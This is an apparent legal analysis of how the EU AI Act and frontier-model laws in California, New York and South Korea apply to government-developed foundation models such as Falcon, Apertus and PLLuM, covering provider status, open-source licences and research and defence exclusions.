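The Commission hinted at its view of research models when it explained why it had raised the lower compute threshold. In a footnote to the guidelines, it described models that non-commercial developers had trained purely for research as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The footnote doesn't give universities an exemption, because it only explains why the Commission raised the threshold. It also covers only models that have a non-commercial developer and a purely research purpose. Apertus may meet the first condition, but it doesn't meet the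 second, because Swisscom offers it to businesses and a Swiss canton uses it to translate official documents.

The Blue Guide's factors produce fairly clear results for most of the state models. TII is a company that has released many generations of Falcon, once asked commercial users for royalties, and distributes its models through Amazon, so its releases are commercial on almost any reading. A university group that uploads one experimental model so that others can check its paper is probably not engaged in commercial activity.

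PLLuM and Apertus fall in between, but closer to TII. The Polish ministry announced 11 models in the second generation alone, and the Swiss institutions have released two versions and are working on another. Both publish models that outsiders can build into their own products. Regularly supplying a product that businesses can use is about as close to a business-related context as a body without customers can get. A court would probably find that both are on the market, although the ministry's public service argument could win. The ministry has taken the cautious view by naming itself as the provider of three models.

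### Models that a government keeps for itself

Under ordinary product rules, something an organisation makes for its own use is not on the market, unless the law in question also covers own use. The limits of this exception are not entirely certain. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's note on the handbook, pointed out that one of the handbook's new examples could narrow the exception.

Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a developer can place a model on the market by using it internally. This happens if the developer uses the model in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It also happens if the developer builds the model into its own AI system and then puts that system into service.

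These rules are broad for governments, because much of what officials do affects somebody's rights. Suppose a ministry in an EU country trains a large model, never releases it, and has its clerks use it to draft decisions on disability benefits. The ministry is the model's provider because the model affects applicants' rights. A ministry that uses its model only to search its own press cuttings has a good case that it is not a provider, provided it hasn't turned the model into an AI system of its own. The Act excludes some models for defence or national security altogether.

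On a literal reading, the rule even covers some foreign governments. If such a government's foreign ministry used its own model to screen visa applications from people living in France, the model could affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission seems very unlikely to pursue such a case.

The Commission's position on internal use is less secure than its position on uploads. It draws on recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but can't create duties that the articles don't contain. The articles define placing on the market as supplying a model commercially, and a ministry that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff isn't obviously supplying it to anyone. The Commission's aim is sensible, since a developer could otherwise avoid all the duties by keeping a powerful model to itself and selling only its results. But a government that challenged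 this interpretation in court would have a reasonable chance of winning.

### Models released only outside the EU

The Blue Guide's test for online sales could help a government that publishes a model for its own citizens without thinking about Europe. Under the test, a seller is selling to the EU only if it aims its offer at people there. It isn't enough that Europeans can open the website. Relevant evidence includes where the seller delivers, the languages on the site and the means of payment.

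The test suits shops better than model repositories, because anyone in the EU can download weights from Hugging Face immediately and for free, so delivery and payment are weak evidence of the developer's intentions. Language is better evidence. The developer of a Saudi model with Arabic documentation, written for Saudi public services, could reasonably claim not to target the EU. TII would struggle to make the same claim for Falcon2-11B, which it trained on several European languages. The Commission's example refers to uploads for direct download "on the Union market" but doesn't explain whether it is enough that people in the EU can download the model.

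A model can also reach the EU through someone else's product. Suppose HUMAIN supplied a model to a company in Dubai, which built it into a translation service and sold the service in Spain. The Commission would regard the model as being on the EU market from then on, with HUMAIN as its provider. HUMAIN could prevent this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, including as part of other products. The company selling the service would then become the model's provider.

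This arrangement protects the state developer, but its customer, the company in Dubai, would have to document a training process it had never seen and summarise data it might never have had. The company could not rely on the open-source exemption, because a licence that bars use in the EU is not a free and open-source licence. A careful company would therefore ask for this documentation before signing a contract, or choose another model.

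The Act may also reach models trained on Britain's public supercomputer. The Commission also lists copying a model onto a customer's own machines as an example of placing it on the market. Cosine plans to let customers run Lumen Sovereign on their own hardware. If a British bank installed a copy in its Frankfurt office, Cosine would probably become a provider under EU law and have to appoint a representative in the EU.

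### Falcon's licences and the open-source exemption

The open-source exemption spares a state developer outside the EU from having to appoint a representative in the EU who answers to the AI Office. Systemic-risk models never qualify. Other models qualify only if their licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute them. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and must not charge for the model in any form.

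TII has changed Falcon's licence terms several times, and the models' treatment under EU law depends on which terms apply. Under the May 2023 licence, researchers could use the models for free, but commercial users had to pay royalties. The Commission treats this combination as monetising a model, so these terms do not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

TII soon dropped the royalties and put Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It lets people do almost anything with a model, including sell products based on it, if they keep the copyright notices and mark their changes. Falcon-40B therefore very likely qualifies for the open-source exemption. TII still needs a copyright policy for it and a public summary of its training content, but no technical documentation or EU representative. Falcon-7B probably doesn't need even the policy or summary,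 because it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

TII released Falcon-180B in September 2023 under a stricter licence. Users could build commercial products with the model, but they needed separate permission from TII to offer it to others as a hosted service. This made commercial sense because many users would have to reach such a large model through a cloud company, and TII kept control over which companies could offer it. But the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for a specific use. Falcon-180B therefore doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, and TII has the heaviest duties for its largest Falcon model.

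TII's later licences resemble Apache 2.0 but add an acceptable use policy that forbids purposes such as breaking the law, harming children and harassing people. The Commission accepts such restrictions if they are proportionate, rest on objective criteria, don't single out particular groups and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on harming children would easily meet these conditions, but a ban on insulting a government would not, and developers under state control may feel some pressure to add one. It also matters whether the developer can change the policy after people have built products on the model, because users then can't be sure of keeping the freedoms the licence gave them. TII's later models probably qualify, but with less certainty than Falcon-40B.

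Apertus is the simplest case because it uses the Apache 2.0 licence and its developers have published far more than the open-source exemption requires. Swisscom's paid services don't endanger the exemption as long as people can also use the model without them. But a future Apertus model above 10^25 FLOP would lose the exemption unless the Commission accepted that the model posed no systemic risk. The Swiss institutions would then have to appoint a representative in the EU, provide the technical documentation and meet the safety duties.

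PLLuM shows how a foreign company's licence can decide a ministry's legal position. Some of its models come under Meta's Llama licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Commission lists limits based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence, even though hardly any licensee will reach this one. Other PLLuM models are restricted to non-commercial use because the team trained them on text it could not license to businesses, and that restriction also disqualifies them. The version based on Mistral Nemo is more likely to qualify, since Mistral released Nemo under Apache 2.0.

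A public body can also lose the exemption by collecting personal data. If people must give personal data to download a model, the Commission treats this like a charge, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. For example, a ministry that required every user's name and employer to report on the model's popularity would lose the exemption and have to prepare technical documentation.

### Why older models have until August 2027

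The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers that had placed a model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because developers of older models often did not keep the records that the Act now requires. The Commission does not expect these providers to retrain a model, or to recover information about its data, if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify what is missing.

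The later deadline covers all the Falcon models from 2023 and 2024 and the first PLLuM models, from February 2025. TII therefore has until August 2027 to publish a training summary for Falcon-180B, almost four years after its release. The first Apertus model came out in September 2025, about a month too late for the transition period. The rules applied immediately to the three second-generation PLLuM models on the ministry's form, which reached the market in May 2026.

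A model's release date doesn't always determine which deadline applies, though. The Commission regards everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, even if it is marketed under a new name. TII released the Falcon-H1 models in May 2025. In January 2026 it released Falcon H1R, which it made by training one of them further. On the Commission's interpretation, Falcon H1R is a version of a model already on the market, so TII probably has until August 2027 to comply for it too. A developer could postpone its duties by continuing to train an old model instead of starting a new one, but only until August 2027, and an old base model usually becomes less competitive well before then.

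The Commission treats a model as reaching the market when it is first uploaded, whereas under ordinary product law each item reaches the market separately. A car that leaves the factory after new safety rules take effect has to meet them even if its design is old. If each download of a model counted as a new item, the transition period would be almost useless, because people continue to download old models.

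### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to simplify it, but did not give model developers more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It leaves unchanged the definitions of a provider and of placing on the market, Articles 53 to 55, and the August 2027 deadline for older models.

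The amended Act gives providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities extra time to comply, until August 2030. Legislators wrote this special rule for the public sector but did not write one for general-purpose models, which is further evidence against reading an unwritten exception for ministries into the Act.

The amendment removed the Commission's power to make the code of practice generally valid throughout the EU by approving it. A state developer that hasn't signed the code still has its duties under the Act, but the Commission can no longer use such an approval to extend the code to it.

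The amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system when the same organisation develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. Exceptions include policing, border control and the courts. If the Polish ministry counts as the developer of both PLLuM and the assistant in its citizens' app, the AI Office in Brussels supervises the assistant instead of a Polish regulator. When an investigation in a member state requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the AI Office, which has no such partner in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

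## Exclusions for research, defence and national security

A government that counts as a provider can still avoid the AI Act's duties if one of the exclusions in Article 2 covers its model. The exclusions depend mostly on what a model or system is for, and much less on who owns it. The Act excludes models made only for scientific research and AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It is unclear whether it also excludes the models inside those systems.

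### Research and nothing else

Article 2(6), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes an AI system or model developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A model built for research isn't excluded if anyone puts it to another use, and a general assistant trained by a ministry doesn't qualify just because a university also experiments with it.

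The Act doesn't define scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, contrasts it with product-oriented research, drawing on the same distinction in EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means controlled work on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, exempt AI research would be small, controlled and not aimed at making better AI products. One of Pistillo's examples is deliberately training a model to misbehave in order to study the failure.

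The analogy with chemicals law works better for purpose than for scale. A tonne limit makes sense for chemicals because people can be exposed to them, but model weights have no comparable quantity, and scientists sometimes need a large model to learn how large models behave. A court might prefer the broader definition of scientific research in EU data protection law, which includes technological development and privately funded work. The word "sole" would still keep most state models outside the exclusion.

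The models that Geodesic Research trained on invented stories about AI probably qualify for the research exclusion, as long as nobody uses them for anything other than research. Apertus doesn't qualify, because a Swiss canton uses it to translate documents. In Pistillo's view, a state laboratory would also lose the exclusion if it used a model to help design its next public release, because improving AI capabilities is product research.

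It is less clear whether the research exclusion covers openly released models. Hacker and colleagues, whom Pistillo cites, argue that a public release probably ends the exclusion because research is unlikely to be its only purpose. A university could strengthen its claim by licensing the weights for research only, but the model would then lose the open-source exemption. If a court rejected the research claim, the university would have to produce more documentation than under an ordinary open licence.

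Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. This exclusion only delays duties, and it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission of a model whose training will exceed 10^25 FLOP, because that duty can arise before training starts. A state that never intends to release its model could argue that it has nothing to notify.

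### Whether the defence exclusion covers models

An AI system is a model together with the software that lets people or machines use it. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. Neither exclusion mentions models.

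Article 2(3) also has a competence clause, under which the Act doesn't apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. This clause isn't limited to AI systems.

On a narrow reading, the defence exclusion leaves general-purpose models inside the Act because it mentions only AI systems. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both mention "AI systems or AI models", so legislators could have named models in the defence exclusion too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, also mentions only systems. So does the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, although its sentence on research covers both. The European Parliament and Council amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change the defence exclusion. On this reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model to an EU army would have to document the model for the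 AI Office, even if the army's system was exempt.

A broad reading relies on the competence clause, which limits the whole Act, including the chapter on models. If an intelligence agency in an EU country had to tell the AI Office what data its model was trained on, the Act would affect national security work. The narrow reading also assumes careful drafting, but the Act defines "putting into service" only for systems and then uses the phrase for models in Article 2(6). Legislators may have left models out of Article 2(3) by a similar mistake. It would also be odd to exempt a secret system but require its owner to explain the model that provides most of its capabilities.

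The narrow reading of the systems clause is the better one, but the competence clause probably still protects a model that an EU government makes for its own security services. The competence clause protects only member states and whoever they entrust with their security tasks, so non-EU governments such as Saudi Arabia's or South Korea's could not normally invoke it. They would instead have to show that they had never placed the model on the EU market, which should be easy for a model they keep secret.

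### Foreign authorities working with European police

Article 2(4) excludes public authorities outside the EU when they use AI systems in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that their country adequately safeguards people's fundamental rights. For example, the exclusion could cover a British police force that uses an AI system to search evidence for a joint investigation with French police.

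Article 2(4) helps few state developers because it covers the use of systems, not the release of models, and applies to authorities rather than companies. SDAIA could qualify if it took part in such an investigation, but TII and HUMAIN probably couldn't, even though states control them. Article 2(4) also counts against any general exemption for foreign governments, because legislators would hardly have needed it if the Act didn't already apply to foreign authorities.

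### What "exclusively" requires

"Exclusively" refers to the purpose for which someone supplies or uses a system, not to everything the system could do. An army's translation tool can be exempt even though it could also translate restaurant menus. Recital 24 deals with three kinds of mixed use:

| What happens | Result under the Act |
|---|---|
| A developer supplies a system for both defence and civilian purposes | The Act applies, and the developer must comply |
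| Someone puts a defence system to civilian use, even temporarily | The Act applies, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies |
| An army uses a civilian system, modified or not | The army's use is exempt, but the developer's duties for the civilian system remain |

Police work and public security count as civilian purposes here. If a military intelligence agency lent its image-analysis system to the border police for a week, the police would have to make sure the system complied with the law.

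The recital has no equivalent rule for models. If an army trains a model in secret and publishes the weights three years later, it probably places the model on the market on the day it publishes, and becomes the provider if the release counts as commercial activity. It would then have to publish a summary of training data that might still be classified. An army that may one day want to publish a model should therefore keep secret data out of the training text, or at least keep good records.

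The underlying difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve civilian and military ends, or protect people and harm them. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief get in. According to Park, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said when announcing his government's security model that AI can find vulnerabilities and exploit them "with ease". Because the model's weights are the same in either case, the law has to rely on the developer's stated purpose and the users' conduct, both of which can change suddenly while the model stays the same.

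### How the Court treats appeals to national security

A government can't take an activity outside EU law just by calling it national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, describes the EU Court of Justice's strict interpretation of security exceptions. In one case, about Poland's refusal to take in asylum seekers under an EU relocation scheme, the Court held that a state must show why it needs to depart from EU law and can't merely cite its security responsibilities.

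*La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the more important judgment for AI, concerned national laws that made telecoms companies keep data on their customers' communications. The Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. A threat to national security must be more serious and specific than the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder, which belongs to public security. The Court also held that EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies, even for national security, and that only what the state does by itself falls outside EU law.

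The AI Act's defence exclusion is wider, because it applies regardless of who carries out the activity. Verfassungsblog presents this as arguably conflicting with the Court's case law, which would prevail over the Act. The objection is weaker for the systems clause than for the competence clause. The EU does not have to regulate every product it could, so legislators were probably free to leave defence systems out of the Act, whoever makes them. But a government that invokes the competence clause claims that the EU has no power over the matter, and the Court examines such claims strictly.

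Models are therefore more exposed to the Court's scrutiny than systems. If the systems clause doesn't cover models, a government has to rely on the competence clause. A model that a security service trains with its own staff and machines should easily qualify under that clause. A model bought from a company is less certain to qualify, although a willing supplier is in a different position from a telecoms company acting under orders.

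The Commission also favours narrow exclusions. In its guidelines on banned uses of AI, it stresses that broad exclusions for defence, security and research would undermine the Act's protective aims, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### The same weights under four owners

Suppose developers on a public supercomputer in an EU country train a model with 100 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. That takes about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes systemic risk. The model is very good at finding software flaws. A company, a university, a ministry and a security service then each release the same weights.

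The company sells access and has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including documentation, a copyright policy, testing, incident reports and security. If it has signed the code of practice, it must also submit a safety framework and a report on the model, according to the European Commission's filing instructions.

If the university puts the weights online for anyone to use, it probably owes the same duties. An open licence doesn't reduce those duties if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The university could argue that one experimental upload isn't a commercial activity, but it could hardly claim that research is the sole purpose of a model that any business may build into a product. If the university instead trained the model for a single study and gave the weights only to three laboratories under a contract that forbids other uses, Article 2(6) would probably remove every duty.

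The ministry publishes the model for use in public services, so it can't rely on the research or defence exclusions. Its best remaining argument is that a free public service isn't a commercial activity. Even so, it probably has all the same obligations as the company.

The security service is unlikely to publish the weights for everyone, but if it does, it has the same duties, because the public won't use them exclusively for national security. If it keeps the model for its own analysts, it probably has no duties, because it supplies the model to nobody and the competence clause protects its work. If it then builds the model into a system for the police, the system comes under the Act. The model would also count as being on the market under the Commission's view of internal use, so all the duties would apply.

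| Release | Duties that survive |
|---|---|
| Company, to customers | All |
| University, to anyone | Probably all |
| University, to three laboratories for one study | Probably none |
| Ministry, to anyone | Probably all |
| Security service, to anyone | Probably all |
| Security service, to its own analysts | Probably none |
| Security service, in a system for the police | Probably all, on the Commission's view |

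A change of owner thus matters mainly because it tends to change who uses the model and why. The differences are much smaller below 10^25 FLOP, where anyone who released the weights under a proper open-source licence would need only a copyright policy and a training summary, so an exclusion would remove only those two obligations.

A model excluded from the AI Act can still be subject to other laws. Verfassungsblog argues that EU data protection law would apply if the security service trained the model on personal data collected by internet companies. That could protect the people whose data was used, but it would do little to stop someone from using the model to break into a hospital's network.

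### Lumen Sovereign's defence customers

Cosine's Lumen Sovereign is a good test of these exclusions because its coalition includes both defence and civilian firms. The Next Web lists BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK alongside Lloyds, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group. The priority uses include cybersecurity, money-laundering investigations, legal document review and healthcare administration.

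A model that also serves civilian customers isn't exclusively for defence. If Cosine supplied its model to a bank in the EU, it would have a provider's duties, no matter how many weapons makers also used the model. Cosine couldn't easily avoid this by selling a separate defence edition of the same weights, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as one model.

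If Cosine sold only to defence firms, the outcome would depend on whether the exclusion covers models. If Thales UK passed a copy of Lumen to its French parent company solely for military work, a system built on Lumen for that work would be exempt. On the narrow reading, under which the exclusion does not cover models, Cosine would still have to meet the duties for the model, unless France had entrusted Cosine with a national security task.

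Verfassungsblog suggests that companies selling to both public security and national security bodies will have to develop at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. This seems overstated, because under Recital 24 an army can use a civilian system without bringing its own use under the Act, so one compliant product can serve both kinds of customer. A company needs a second version only if its defence customer wants something that the civilian rules forbid or make too expensive.

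### South Korea's security model

South Korea's planned security model would be harder to exempt than its name suggests. *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government planned to use the model in the public sector before the end of 2026, then consider offering it to private companies later that year or in early 2027.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply while the model stays in South Korea. But if an EU government followed the same plan, it would have trouble showing that the model served national security alone. The public sector includes tax offices, schools and hospitals, and protecting their computers from everyday attacks looks more like public security under the Court's definition. The government would have a much stronger case if the model protected only military networks. If it offered the model to private companies, it could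 no longer argue that the model's purpose was exclusively national security.

The Korean plan could also come under the Act through exports. If the ministry released the model under its own name and a Korean manufacturer installed it at a factory in Poland, the ministry might become a provider in the EU, provided the supply was commercial and the ministry hadn't ruled out use in the EU. South Korea could not invoke its own national security, because the competence clause protects only member states. Bae said that advanced AI models are "almost like nuclear weapons", and a government that shares this view is unlikely to welcome EU requests for documentation.

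### Whether the exclusions are justified

The strongest legal reason for the security exclusion is that the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so EU legislators can't take it over by passing an AI law. According to the recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, international law is a more suitable framework for military systems, especially where armed forces use lethal force.

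The main practical reason for excluding defence and national security is secrecy. A report on a serious incident could reveal to an enemy that an attack had worked. Technical documentation could reveal which languages, weapons or networks an intelligence agency is studying. A training summary is even less suitable because it is public. The argument for excluding research is the cost of compliance. A doctoral student who trains a small model to study how it memorises text poses little danger and has no staff to handle compliance.

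The first objection to the security exclusion is that it is vague. Member states have no common definition of national security, and Verfassungsblog reports that civil society groups fear governments will invoke it for ordinary border control. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments used national security to escape EU oversight. The exclusion also lifts duties, including the duty to protect weights from theft, for some of the models most likely to have dangerous abilities. A security service presumably guards its files well for its own reasons, but the Act does not require anyone to check, and a model stolen from it would be as dangerous as one stolen from a company.

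Neither the treaty nor the need for secrecy justifies all of the Act's exclusions. The treaty limits the EU's power over national intelligence agencies, but it doesn't clearly require an exemption for every private company that makes defence systems. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish summaries, but a weaker reason to rule out confidential checks by a national inspector with security clearance. Member states could set up such checks under their own laws.

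In 2024 Vogiatzoglou thought the national security exclusion might have little practical effect, because security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI without industry, and companies may see little profit in products for national security alone. This prediction is weaker for governments that train their own models, because they can build one for their security services without relying on civilian sales to fund it.

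## What the laws of the United States, South Korea, China, Britain and the Gulf states cover

Outside the EU, few laws bind the developers of foundation models. The three that depend on training compute, in California, New York and South Korea, apply their safety duties above 10^26 FLOP. That is about 13 times the compute used to train Apertus 1.5, and no state model with published figures has reached it yet. China's main rules have no compute threshold and apply once a developer offers a service to the public. Britain, the UAE and Saudi Arabia appear to have no binding law aimed specifically at model developers.

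### Whether California's "person" includes a government

The US federal government has not adopted a general AI law, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park's 2026 study of South Korea's AI law. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The main American laws on frontier developers now come from two states.

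California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, does not define "person". TII and HUMAIN would easily count as persons because they are companies, but a ministry or a public university might not.

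California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in 2006, in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation*. It held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The court looked at what the legislature had meant and whether including public bodies would infringe their sovereign powers. It thought heavy damages could keep the districts from educating children.

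On this approach, SB 53 probably covers a public university in California, because publishing a report on a model would hardly stop the university from teaching. In the same Act, legislators planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster they wanted to place within the University of California, and did not exempt it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that SB 53 has no explicit exception for academic institutions.

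Other parts of the text suggest that legislators were thinking only of companies. The Act does not apply where it conflicts with a contract between "a federal government entity and a frontier developer", which implies that the two are different parties. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The US constitution gives federal agencies stronger protection, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent.

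The position of a foreign government's ministry is the least certain. California's rule about sovereign powers comes from cases about the state's own public bodies, so it offers little guidance on Polish ones. Such a ministry would more likely rely on state immunity, the rule of international law that limits when one state's courts or authorities may act against another state.

### An institute with no sales

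SB 53 has two tiers of duties, the first of which applies to every frontier developer. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers.

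A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

A state institute with no sales seems at first to belong in the lower tier, however much computing it uses. It would then have no duty to publish a risk framework. The Act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so the institute would not face them even if it failed to report a death caused by its model.

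The affiliate rule could change this result. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, whose revenue is far above $500 million, so HUMAIN would be a large developer even with no revenue of its own.

TII could be one too. Abu Dhabi's government owns the oil company ADNOC, and if it also controls TII through the technology council, the two are under common control. The definition doesn't require their controller to be a person, so this applies even if a government doesn't count as one. A court might be reluctant to add oil sales to a research institute's accounts, but the wording seems to require it.

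It is also unclear what counts as revenue for a public body, because the Act doesn't define the term. Universities commonly report grants and tuition fees as revenue, and a large public university can pass $500 million on those alone. But a ministry gets its budget from the treasury, and few accountants would call that gross revenue.

The revenue test serves its purpose poorly for state laboratories. According to the Act's findings, legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but an institute that can pay for 10^26 operations is not small in any relevant way. California could fix this when it reviews the Act's definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, partly to ensure that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced developers. A test based on training cost would treat a state laboratory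 and a company alike.

SB 53 also differs from the EU's one-third rule in how it treats adapted models. A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. If a ministry took a foreign model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP and added a small amount of training in its own language, the better reading is that it would not become a frontier developer. Governments that follow Poland's method could therefore publish very capable models without taking on any duties under SB 53.

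### New York's exceptions for its own institutions

New York's RAISE Act defines "person", which resolves the question California left open. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its compute threshold and revenue test are the same as California's. The definition, in the official text of the amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), lists individuals, companies, corporations and several other kinds of entity, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

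This wording almost certainly leaves out ministries. The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental, so a state-owned company could argue that the law doesn't cover it either. TII, which describes itself as the research arm of a government council, has a plausible case. HUMAIN's case is weaker because it is a commercial company with a state owner. Both would face the objection that the list names companies without mentioning who owns them, and a court may be reluctant to exempt a competitor of OpenAI just because its shareholder is a sovereign wealth fund.

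The amendment exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The RAISE Act would not apply if Columbia University trained a frontier model to study it, but it would if Columbia sold the model to banks. The exemption doesn't cover universities elsewhere, although a public one could still argue that it is a governmental body and not a person. The University of California might therefore fall outside New York's law while Stanford, a private university, would not, even if their models were identical.

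New York also exempted its own public computing project, Empire AI, from its law regulating private frontier developers, and did not limit the exemption to research. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) describes the project's institute at the University at Buffalo as a state-owned research and computing facility. The consortium that manages it is a not-for-profit corporation, so the arrangement resembles the one in Bristol. The exemption covers both the institute and the consortium.

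The exemption can be defended on practical grounds, because Empire AI mainly serves academics and a machine's operator isn't usually a model's developer. The exemption names only the consortium and the institute, so a company that trained a frontier model on the Empire AI computer would not be exempt. But if the institute itself trained and released a frontier model, New York's law would impose no duties on it, even though the risks would be the same as from a company's model.

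The RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than California's law for the developers it covers. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties for large developers can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer. HUMAIN would therefore have to disclose its Saudi state ownership to a New York regulator.

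The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A state laboratory abroad could avoid the Act by keeping its model out of New York, but this would be hard if it published the weights for anyone to download, because the Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy.

### South Korea's operators include state agencies

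Of these laws, South Korea's AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, is the clearest about public bodies. It took full effect on 22 January 2026 and regulates "AI business operators". According to Park, the definition covers companies, groups, individuals, government agencies, municipal agencies and public institutions that engage in business related to the AI industry. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a partial translation of the law, uses "National Institutions" to refer collectively to the national government, local governments and public institutions.

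A ministry that publishes a free model could argue that it doesn't meet the condition about business, much as it could argue in the EU that its upload isn't a commercial activity. The argument is weaker in Korea because the definition's word for business, *saeop*, can also mean a project, and ministries use it for their own programmes. It would also be strange for the definition to name state agencies but cover them only when they charged money.

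Under South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree, an operator has safety duties if its AI system was trained with a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* confirms that a system must meet all three conditions. The operator then has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

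South Korea's government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes to public procurement, vulnerable groups and support for start-ups, so the threshold of 10^26 from January probably still stands.

No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in early 2026. The planned frontier programme, with its 10,000 chips, could produce the first. If the government sets up a special purpose company to train the model, that company will be an operator whoever owns its shares. The condition about state-of-the-art technology may matter more than ownership, because the programme aims to match the leading Chinese open-source models, and its developer could argue that a model at that level is behind the state of the art and therefore exempt. A regulator would do better to assess what the model can do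 than to compare it with the state of the art.

The science ministry is the regulator under the Act, and it also promotes Korean AI. It receives the safety reports, runs the contest among companies, and announced the national security model. If the ministry released that model under its own name and the model met all three conditions, the ministry would submit its safety reports to its own minister.

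The South Korean government set a one-year grace period, from January 2026, in which it investigates only serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. Fines under the Act can't exceed 30 million won, or about $20,000.

Some duties apply below 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who provides a generative AI service must tell users that it runs on AI and label its output. A ministry with a chatbot based on a 7-billion-parameter model would have to do both if it counts as an operator. These duties help people recognise AI but don't require anyone to test the underlying model.

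South Korea is more lenient than the European Commission about models that a government keeps for itself. The Act covers those who develop AI and provide it to others, or who provide products or services that use it. Under the ministry's guidelines, an organisation that only uses an AI product in its own work is a "user", whom the law protects. Park criticises this result because a company that screens job applicants with bought software is protected, while the applicants mostly are not. A government department that used its own model internally would presumably be treated the same way as the company, since it would not be providing the model to anyone.

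Article 4(2) of the South Korean act excludes AI that serves only national defence or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. A presidential decree designates the excluded systems, so an agency can't declare its own model exempt. The planned security model would have trouble qualifying, as it would under EU law, because its intended users go well beyond the security services.

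The Act also covers developers abroad whose activities affect Korea's market or users. They must appoint a representative in Korea if they pass any of several thresholds, including annual revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of a million Korean users late in the previous year. The developer of a free model such as Falcon or Apertus could therefore come under the law without earning anything in Korea, although few state models are likely to have that many users there.

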